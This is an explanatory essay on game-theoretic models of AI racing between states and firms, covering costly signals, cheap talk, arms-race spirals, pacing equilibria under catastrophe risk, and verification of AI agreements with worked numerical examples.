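Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew from Europe at the end of the Cold War and so gave up what an expansionist Soviet leader would have wanted to keep. The case fits the theory well, but the theory does not explain why Soviet aims had changed.

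### When the deceiver has more to gain

In the example, being trusted is worth 3 to a benign state and 1.6 to a hostile one, so the benign state will give up more to be trusted. Trust can be worth more to the hostile state when the doubt is about what a leading state will do after it has won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that expects a decisive strategic advantage and wants its rival to believe that it won't use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. Otherwise the rival may attack first.

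Suppose that avoiding the attack is worth 5 to any leader, and that exploiting the advantage is worth a further 10 to a leader who intends to do so. An honest leader would pay up to 5 to be believed, and a dishonest one up to 15. In this case, a sunk cost (money that is gone whatever happens) can't show that a leader is honest, because a dishonest leader would match any sum an honest one was willing to spend.

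A leader could make its promise credible by tying its hands, which means arranging a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word. A penalty of 12 would make exploitation unprofitable, and an honest leader would never incur it. *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers costs paid in instalments and costs that a state can later recover. The difficulty with any penalty is that somebody has to impose it on a state that may by then be able to defeat everyone else. To be credible, the penalty would have to take effect before the leader gained its advantage, or work in a way that the advantage could not undo.

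### Testing gestures about AI

In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how governments could credibly reveal their intentions in AI and assess those of others. It pointed out that the companies leading much of the work may have different incentives from their home states. A company's gesture is therefore little evidence of its government's aims unless it also binds the government. Any gesture can usefully be judged by how much more it would burden a state that planned to race than one that did not.

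Publishing safety research usually fails this test, because even a racing state has reason to help its rival avoid an AI disaster that would harm them both. Publishing can reveal how a state's systems work, but this harms honest and dishonest states alike. The research may still persuade the rival that racing is dangerous, so that it needs less trust to cooperate. That is a good reason to publish, but it does not make the publisher more trustworthy.

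A state can make a promise of restraint more convincing by opening its data centres to visitors. Any state that does so risks exposing secrets, but a state that is secretly racing also risks exposing the race. Openness is informative because of this extra risk, which disappears if the racer can move the work to another site or if visitors cannot tell one kind of training from another. If visits reveal too much, a benign state will refuse them too, so a refusal is then weak evidence of bad faith.

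A state gives up nothing by announcing a pause until it actually stops, and how much it gives up then depends on timing. A leader that is years ahead can stop for six months at little risk, and so can a follower that is waiting for chips. Either might do so while planning to race later. A pause would be most convincing from a state that was about to overtake its rival or be overtaken, because a state that cared mainly about winning would lose most by stopping then. Benign states are also least likely to offer a pause at that point, for the same reason.

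### What talk can do

Governments usually talk before they make sacrifices to show good faith. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice and that nobody can enforce. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk is useless, because a state does best to race even if it believes its rival. In a stag hunt, a believable statement could raise a state's confidence that its rival will hold back from 40% to 60%, and so change its choice.

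The economist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a promise to cooperate should not be believed even in a stag hunt. In the example, the rival's restraint is worth 4.6 to a state that intends to restrain and 1.6 to one that intends to race. Both gain if the rival restrains, so both will promise restraint, and the rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of state it faces.

This objection is powerful, but *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that talk can still work when states differ in how much they need to know what the rival will do. It also shows that talk may be necessary, because without it a very small doubt can grow until an arms race is certain.

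### How a small doubt becomes an arms race

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to arm. If neither arms, both get a payoff of 0. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a large loss. Arming lowers a state's payoff by an amount that only that state knows, but brings a small gain if its rival is unarmed. That amount can include the money spent, the leader's dislike of arming, and how much the leader would rather spend the money on something else.

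Suppose a state loses 10 if only its rival arms and gains 0.4 if only it arms, and each state's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A state with a cost below 0.4 arms whatever its rival does. These hard-liners make up 5% of possible states. A state that faces a 5% chance of an armed rival will arm if its own cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88, which is true of 11% of possible states. An 11% chance of facing an armed rival leads 18% to arm, and the same reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Both states arm for certain, although there is a 90% chance that neither is a hard-liner and that both would have preferred to stay unarmed together.

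Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens, however rare the hard-liners are, whenever the distribution of costs meets what they call the multiplier condition. The condition is that, for every cost k, the share of possible states with a cost of k or less is at least k divided by the loss from being the only unarmed state. In the example, the condition holds at every cost. At a cost of 4, for instance, the share is one half, which is more than 4/10. The condition fails when enough states have a high cost. At some point the doubt then gives no more states a reason to arm, and an equilibrium with some restraint exists if the gain from arming alone is small enough.

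*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for a case in which the spiral stops. In the example, if the cost of arming ranges from 0 to 12, some states would rather be defenceless than arm. Only 17% of possible states then arm, although the loss and the gain are the same as before.

The result depends on a wide spread of possible rivals, including a series of intermediate types, each slightly harder to frighten than the last. Kydd's model has only two types, so a state that is 95% sure of its rival's good intentions can safely show restraint. The spiral also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knew one state's cost, and that cost was not very low, both states could usually avoid the race. A leader that made its own aims unmistakable could therefore help prevent a race even if it remained unsure of the follower's aims.

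The model has no shared risk, but the same spiral can occur in the AI stag hunt. Suppose each government has its own private estimate of c, equally likely to be anything from 1.5 to 3.5. A government restrains only if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is at least 1.6/c, so 5% of possible governments again race whatever they expect the rival to do. Repeating the calculation as the chance of restraint falls leads every government to race. If the estimates run from 1.4 to 5.4 instead, 5% still race regardless, but the spiral stops with 91% restraining. The outcome depends on how many governments fear disaster enough to restrain despite some doubt about the rival.

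### When talks stop the spiral

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious way to use talk, with tough states saying "hawk" and peaceful ones saying "dove", fails under the multiplier condition. A rival that hears "hawk" will arm in self-defence, so tough states would rather say "dove", and an arms race follows whatever anyone says.

In the solution, states fall into three groups according to their cost of arming. Low-cost states say "dove" because they want an unarmed victim, and high-cost states say it because they want peace. States in between are willing to stay unarmed but especially want to avoid guessing wrong about their rival, so they say "hawk", which lets them learn what the rival will do. If both states say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", high-cost states stay unarmed and low-cost states arm.

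An exchange of "dove" messages reassures peaceful states because it rules out a rival from the middle group, leaving only very tough or peaceful ones. This creates a gap in the chain of increasingly worried states. Talk cannot stop the toughest states from occasionally exploiting peaceful ones, because the toughest states have no reason to reveal themselves.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of restraint approaches 100% as hard-liners become rarer. In the example, where costs range from 0 to 8, their equations show how rare hard-liners must be for restraint to be likely.

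| Chance that a state is a hard-liner | Neither arms, without talk | Neither arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 1% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 81% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 95% |

Going from 0% to 44% is a large improvement, but a government would need extraordinary confidence in its rival to expect talk alone to solve the problem. These results also come from the best of several equilibria. In another, both states ignore whatever the other says and arm.

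Baliga and Sjöström match the three strategies to historical leaders. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, Germany took a hard line, and a naval race followed. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement he did not intend to keep, limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. The examples show that leaders use all three strategies, but are too few and too carefully chosen to show that the model explains the outcomes.

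Whether talks such as the US–China dialogue of 2026 can help therefore depends first on whether both governments see their situation as a stag hunt. Talk also cannot correct misperception. If a state might mistake a harmless training run for racing, it needs better monitoring. Reassurance may still be possible where talk is weak, because states can also send costly signals. Acharya and Ramsay present their 2013 model as support for offensive realism, but Yoder and Haynes note that it allows states only cheap talk and so leaves these signals out.

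### Trust in a race that somebody has to stop

The models so far are about whether states will start racing. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two AI companies already competing with each other described the problem of stopping. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask how far such a race will go.

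In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, both face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. This risk depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

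A firm wants to continue as long as doing so raises its future profits at a faster rate than the hazard. When each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, this rule sets a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology goes. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced beyond its starting point. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed, at every moment, that its rival was about to stop. That belief is too optimistic because the rival is keeping pace.

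The firms do not pass the upper limit because either one can end the race there. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because the gain from continuing no longer justifies the risk. In equilibrium, either both stop together at the upper limit, or one stops earlier and the other goes somewhat further without reaching the limit.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30%. When the firms are level, it adds another 50%, because the better firm takes a larger share of the market. The hazard starts at 20% and grows exponentially. The firms stop when the hazard is between 43% and 80%. By then, the chance that disaster has already struck is between 44% and 78%. The example is only illustrative, but it shows that an orderly stop can come very late.

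### Why faster monitoring can hurt before it helps

Fudenberg and Koh next consider what happens when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even if each knows that the other is rational. Stopping may not be worthwhile because the firm that stopped would fall behind, and the danger would continue, for too long before its rival responded.

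They then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops, and trust is the probability that it is not. In their main example, the hazard is so high that two rational firms would both like to stop immediately. If the unit of time is a year, the chance of disaster in the first year is 63%. With news taking three years on average, their formulas give three zones:

- Below 7.5% trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
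- Between 7.5% and 24%, there are two possibilities: rational firms all stop at once, or nobody ever stops.
- Above 24%, a firm would be willing to stop first if its rival seemed likely to race on. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust it is 10%.

The first boundary comes from the same formula as the 53% threshold at the start of this section, but is much lower because mutual restraint is worth over eight times as much as mutual racing here. The "racing alone" payoff now goes to a firm that keeps going until it hears that its rival has stopped, and then stops too. Faster news makes waiting safer and more tempting, so it takes more trust to keep both firms to a joint stop. But faster news also makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

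The table shows both effects at 8% trust. Payoffs are in years of current profit.

| A firm's plan | News takes 3 years | News takes 1 year | News takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for news that the rival has stopped, then stop | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first, while the rival races until it hears | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
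| Race forever, as the rival does | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When news takes three years to arrive, a joint stop can hold because stopping now is better than waiting. When it takes one year, waiting is better, so the joint stop breaks down. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race to disaster. When news takes six months, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, and a race to disaster is no longer certain. The improvement is small at this level of trust, because the probability that two rational firms race forever may still be as high as 90%. At 20% trust, that probability is at most 12%.

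In this example, faster monitoring does harm only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, it moves the firms directly from the middle zone to the safer one. The result is therefore a better argument for making inspections fast and building trust at the same time than for opposing inspections in general.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and suggest only in a footnote that the players might also be countries such as the United States and China. A government that will not stop whatever its rival does fits their "crazy" type well. But their rule that nobody can restart is a poor fit for governments, because a government that has paused can order its laboratories back to work. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their upper limit on how long the race lasts would then no longer hold. Threats to resume could prolong a race beyond that limit, or could persuade both sides to stop much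 earlier.

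## Letting the game run over time

Governments repeatedly decide how fast to develop AI, with every budget and every large training run. This lets a state threaten to respond to its rival's last choice, which it can't do in a one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a state gets 2 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone. Suppose two states play this game every year and both use a **grim trigger** strategy, in which each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Compared with continued mutual restraint, a state that races first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year.

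### Threats that need a next round

The threat works if the states care enough about later years. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Lasting restraint is worth 2/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so restraint holds when δ is at least 0.5. With R, T and P as in the last section, the general condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

At a δ of 0.9, a state gets 20 from restraint and 12 from cheating. A much milder punishment would still deter cheating, since a state that cheated would lose 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 from two years of racing, more than the 1 it gained. Milder punishments are also safer when states make mistakes. If there is a 5% chance each year that one state wrongly concludes the other has raced, a pact with a grim trigger lasts 20 years on average and then ends in a permanent race.

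If both states know which round is the last, the threat of punishment fails. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both race then. They therefore have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no known end, sufficiently patient players can sustain restraint, a result called the folk theorem. But restraint is not guaranteed, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium, and so are many agreements that divide the gains unevenly.

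States therefore have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models the two steps together. Fearon accepts that retaliation can enforce a deal, as when each of two states spares the other's spy satellites for fear of losing its own. But the more states value future payoffs, the more worthwhile it is to hold out for better terms. Suppose one draft treaty gives the leader 2.5 a year and the follower 1.5, another gives the reverse, and each state gets 1 a year while they race, until they agree. At a δ of 0.8, a state that expects its rival to give in within four years does better to hold out than to accept the worse draft. At 0.95, it would hold out for up to 21 years. Retaliation could enforce either draft at both values of δ. Fearon suggests that this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than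 the older theory, in which patience only helped cooperation. States bargaining over an AI agreement would also keep racing until they settled on terms.

AI also weakens the argument in another way, because a threat to race later means little to a state that has already won. Suppose one year of racing alone has an even chance of producing a decisive breakthrough, worth W to the winner, after which nobody can punish it. At a δ of 0.9, cheating is then worth 3 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5W. This exceeds the 20 from lasting restraint once W passes 25, so the prize need only be a quarter larger than the value of restraint to make cheating worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) goes further and treats any breakout that the rival fails to answer in time as final, so its game has no later punishment.

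### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues build this ending into a repeated version of their model. In each round, with probability p, nobody reaches AGI, and the states collect an interim return from lesser advances and play again. Each state's return is C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs of the one-shot game and play ends. The average number of rounds that pass without AGI is p/(1 − p), which is nine when p is 0.9 and a quarter when p is 0.2.

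In the simpler version, each state picks one pace and keeps it. Its total payoff is the one-shot payoff plus p/(1 − p) times its interim return. Steady restraint is an equilibrium when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < [p/(1 − p)](C − F).

The left side is what a state that races alone gains when AGI arrives, and the right side is what it loses before then.

In the other version, the states use a grim trigger. Restraint then holds when

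c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the loss from the permanent race that follows cheating, and the right side is the gain from one round of cheating. The head start benefits the cheating state only if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise the state gets F instead of the D it would have received in a mutual race.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 1, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Let C be 1, D 0.8, E 0.5 and F 1.5, so that racing alone also gives the highest payoff in the interim. The table gives one state's total payoff.

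| The state's plan | p = 0.9 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, as its rival does | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Race throughout while its rival holds back | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| Race once, then both race | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| Race throughout, as its rival does | 12.2 | 5.2 |

When p is 0.9, the rival's response cuts the value of cheating from 20.1 to 13.0, which is less than the 15.0 from restraint, so the pact holds. When p is 0.2, there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond, so the response cuts the value of cheating only from 7.0 to 6.6, and the pact fails. With these numbers, the pact holds when p is above about 0.47.

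Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make steady restraint easier. This is true only if C is greater than F, meaning that a state gets more from restraint than from racing alone during the wait. In the example F is greater, so a long wait makes restraint harder. If c were 3, the one-shot game would be a stag hunt, but at a p of 0.9 a state could get 18.1 by racing throughout against a restrained rival and only 15 by holding back. Nobody has measured C and F for states. F may well be larger, because a government whose companies sell the best AI probably earns more in the interim than one whose companies hold back, unless an accident turns the public against the technology.

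The model also keeps p the same in every round, whatever the states do. Racing affects who reaches AGI first and how dangerous it is, but not when it arrives. Abraham and colleagues suggest that p might instead change as knowledge accumulates, which could break a pact long before AGI is close. Suppose p is 0.9 this round and both states know that it will drop permanently to 0.2 in the next. Whatever happens now, both will race from the next round on, expecting 5.2 each. Holding back this round is therefore worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (1 + 5.2) = 6.18, and racing alone is worth 0.1 × 6.6 + 0.9 × (1.5 + 5.2) = 6.69. So both race now, and by the same logic they would have raced in every earlier round. A pact has a better chance if nobody can predict when AGI will become imminent.

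### Danger that builds while the race goes on

In the RAND model, disaster can happen only when AGI arrives. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh let danger build up during the race. That month Dario Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon backed him. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

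Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and can restart after a pause. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It then arrives at a hazard rate λ and ends both firms' profits. The hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous system still exists.

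A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Each firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two level firms move along the safety threshold at speed g, so they run no risk. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader waits for it when waiting is worthwhile. The firms decide by looking only at where both of them and the threshold are now. Nobody punishes past behaviour. Economists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the main theorem has three parts:

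- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps two level firms pacing forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the theorem uses an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

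Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. The lower one comes from comparing the payoffs of two firms that start level on the threshold. If they pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and the firms discount them at 3, so each expects 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current profit. If they race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but the hazard reduces their expected value, so each expects 1/(2 + λ) times its current profit.

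| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, either firm can secure at least 0.43 by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither will accept 0.40. The upper cutoff concerns a firm on the threshold that is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing to speed g, the firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1, and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 1, the firm does better by slowing down, even against such a rival.

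Between the cutoffs, the firms face something like a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm on the threshold leads by 0.1. Its expected payoff is 0.345 if it races and 0.340 if it slows down but its rival races past the threshold anyway. By the paper's formulas, the payoff rises to 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it draws level. The leader therefore risks little by slowing, and doing so is worthwhile if it thinks there is at least about a 17% chance that its rival will pace. The stag hunt in the last section required a 53% chance. The requirement is lower here because the leader can go back to racing as soon as it sees that its rival has not slowed.

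These payoffs are for firms that start on the threshold. Firms that start above it have to pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, two equally advanced firms will pause only if they are less than 0.035 above the threshold, which means a wait of up to 0.07 units of time. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait up to 0.19 units. Further above the threshold, both firms race even under the "pacing" strategy, so the model gives little reason to expect a pause if AI is already well ahead of safety.

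### What favours pacing

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that keeps pace with the threshold gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.7. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can. The race then pulls away from the threshold slowly and takes a long time to become dangerous.

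A higher hazard favours pacing because it lowers the value of racing and leaves the value of pacing unchanged. Some safety improvements can therefore backfire, as they did in Stafford and colleagues' model. If engineers cut the hazard above the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4, the value of racing rises to 0.42 and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Two firms that had faced no risk could end up racing, with a 33% chance of disaster per unit of time. Raising g has the opposite effect. The effect of safety research therefore depends on whether it allows more capable systems to be safe or only makes it less dangerous to exceed the safe level.

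Patience can help, but for a different reason than in the ordinary repeated game. With a constant hazard, it does not affect the cutoffs, which do not contain r. If the hazard rises with distance, patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also lets firms respond to past behaviour, so they can again use a grim trigger. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, two firms on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other races, provided that each prefers pacing together to racing together at every level of capability they will pass through. In the example, this gives the same lower cutoff of 0.5. The threat makes no difference because both firms see each other's speed at once, so the race begins immediately and a cheat gets no head start, whereas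 in the RAND model a cheat always gets a head start of one round.

Cooperation in this model is not always safe. If r + λ is less than α, both firms can do better by taking turns than by pacing, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Each tolerates its rival's turn because its own will follow. An outsider who saw one firm waiting might think the agreement was working, even though the other firm was exposing everyone to risk.

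### When a rival's advance stays hidden

AI companies use systems internally before they release them, which the paper represents as a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and otherwise races forever. A firm that cheats therefore races unseen for a time L and gains a lead of (1 − g)L. It keeps that lead permanently because its rival has the same top speed.

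Let B(L) be the payoff from cheating. With a constant hazard, the paper's formula becomes

B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b)e^(−aL),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. At a hazard of 0.7, a is 2.2 and b is 2.7. With no lag, cheating is worth 1/2.7 = 0.370, the same as mutual racing. With an endless lag it is worth 1/2.2 = 0.455, because the rival never responds. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the longest lag that pacing can survive solves

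0.455 − 0.084e^(−2.2L) = 0.4.

This gives e^(−2.2L) = 0.648, so L = 0.197. Pacing holds if a rival's advance becomes visible within about 0.2 units of time, and fails if it takes longer. The same calculation gives the limit for other hazards.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

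At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing needs no detection, because a firm would not want to run ahead even if nobody ever found out. Below 0.5, no amount of visibility is enough to sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, greater visibility can partly make up for a lower hazard. Faster safety progress also makes a longer lag tolerable. At a hazard of 0.7, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the longest tolerable lag from 0.20 to 0.55.

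How long 0.2 is depends on the unit of time. If the unit is a year, the limit is about ten weeks, but racing carries a 50% chance of disaster per year. A discount rate of 3 also means that firms value profits a year away at only 5% of profits now. If the unit is a decade, the limit is about two years, the chance of disaster is about 7% per year of racing, and the discount rate is 30% a year. The second reading is easier to believe, but both only illustrate the calculation, and nobody has estimated these quantities for AI.

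The paper suggests that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an evaluator such as METR working inside each company. This shortens the lag without requiring anyone to release a system early. The model treats the evaluator as free, whereas monitoring a treaty would cost money.

Seeing a rival's sprint earlier never hurts in this model, whereas faster news could break up a joint stop in Fudenberg and Koh's first model. The results differ because here a firm that paces can respond to a rival's sprint as soon as it sees it, and neither firm doubts that the other is rational.

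### From firms to states

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about firms, and a footnote says only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. A government would presumably also care about its citizens' lives, which would make racing less attractive to it than to a firm facing the same hazard.

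Secrecy makes restraint harder for states. A company has to release its systems to earn money from them, so its rivals find out roughly what it can do. A government can use a system for espionage, cyberattacks or further AI research without showing it to anyone. The hidden system brings benefits and creates danger before the rival can see it, a possibility the model rules out. The lag before the rival sees it may also never end, since a military programme may never release a public product. At a hazard of 0.7, a government in this position would cheat.

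In the model, news may arrive late but is always accurate. In practice, governments could misread what they saw, and one mistake would set off the permanent race. They could agree on a shorter punishment, but even a few months of racing above the threshold might cause the disaster the pact was meant to prevent.

The two firms also have the same profit function and the same top speed. States differ in both, so each has its own condition for restraint, and a pact holds only if the more tempted state's condition is met. Suppose the follower's progress raises its payoff at a rate of 2.5 instead of 2, perhaps because it has more to gain from modernising its army. Its lower cutoff is then 0.75, so at a hazard of 0.7 it would race even though the leader would still rather pace. In the one-shot model of Roussel and colleagues, the follower likewise had to fear losing control much more than the leader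 did before it would join a pause. Unequal top speeds are a further problem, because a state with few chips can do little to punish a cheat by racing.

Both firms know the hazard and can see the threshold, but two governments might disagree about either. If one puts the hazard at 0.7 and the other at 0.4, the second will think racing is better for both of them and will not keep to a pace for long. If they agree on the hazard but disagree about which systems are safe, a government that believes it is keeping exactly to the threshold will seem to the other to be racing.

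The model differs most from the fears about AI in that nobody can win outright. A lead raises profits, but the other firm stays in business and can always race in return. As a result, pacing becomes easier when each side's progress hurts the other more, because the gains from a mutual race largely cancel out. If β, which measures that harm, rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and at a hazard of 0.7 the longest tolerable lag rises from 0.20 to 0.31. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, one side does win outright, and hostility makes the race more dangerous. Two states that expect a long contest with no final winner could take some encouragement from the pacing result. If either believes that a secret lead of a few months would settle the contest for good, the low-p column of the RAND example is the better guide.

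## Working out what verification an agreement needs

In the last section, two firms could keep a pact only if each saw the other's advance soon enough. States that want to see each other's advances that early have to pay for inspectors and open their own sites to them. Even then, an agreement works only if each state prefers signing to racing and, once it has signed, prefers complying to cheating. Closer inspection discourages cheating, but it can also discourage states from signing.

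### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals that cut their forces in step would save money and keep the same balance of power, yet they have seldom agreed to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for this, by letting inspectors look anywhere. They think states refuse because inspectors who can prove that a state is not arming may also learn how to attack it.

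In their model, one state may arm, and its rival watches and decides how to respond. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival notices the attempt with probability τ. The state keeps an agreement not to arm if

δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]L ≥ δλW − k.

Here δ is again the weight on the next period, L is the most the state can lose if the agreement collapses, and W is how much new weapons would improve its position. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. Cheating comes to light either because the rival catches it or because it succeeds.

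Suppose the issues in dispute are worth 50 in all. Conflict would destroy 5 of this (L = 5), leaving the rival with 30 and the state that might arm with 15. New weapons would raise that 15 to 35, a gain of 20 (W = 20). Let k be 0.5 and δ be 0.98. If arming has a 10% chance of success per period, the rival has to notice 22% of attempts. If the chance is 20%, it has to notice 62%.

Spies and satellites may be good enough to reach that rate without any inspectors. If they are not, the state has to open its sites, but the rival must also not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. In the example with faster arming, the rival's payoff from conflict starts at 30, and the deal fails if inspections raise it above about 31.5. With slower arming, the limit is about 33.5. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires closer inspection, but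 the inspections can give the rival less of an advantage before the deal fails.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The rival would see cheating at once and could respond just as it would have done without a deal. This ability to respond is doubtful for AI, because a state that has paused its own programme may need months to restart it, and the deal would then have slowed its response.

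### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but never convinced the United States that it had. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspections of the office and the palaces more than any others. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

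Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies could easily count it. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material.

The Cold War treaties followed the same pattern. The first limits on long-range missiles, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites for verification. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, covered mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed inspectors to monitor one Soviet missile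 factory continuously, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

The contrast between battleships and aircraft is the best of this evidence, because the same governments made both decisions in the same years. The Iraqi case is weaker. Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough enough inspections would have satisfied Washington, but American-led teams carried out the thorough search they cite after the invasion had removed Saddam's government. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented.

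### Data centres and model weights

Data centres are more like aircraft factories than battleships, because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the difficulty states face in limiting a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspecting data centres is especially dangerous, because the building used to train a new system may also serve millions of customers and hold a company's private code.

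Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, make the problem worse. A state that copied its rival's weights during an inspection could run the system on chips it already owned, whereas a state that stole a missile's blueprints would still need a factory to build the missile. An agreement is therefore easier to accept if inspectors count chips, measure power use and check how much training took place without seeing the weights.

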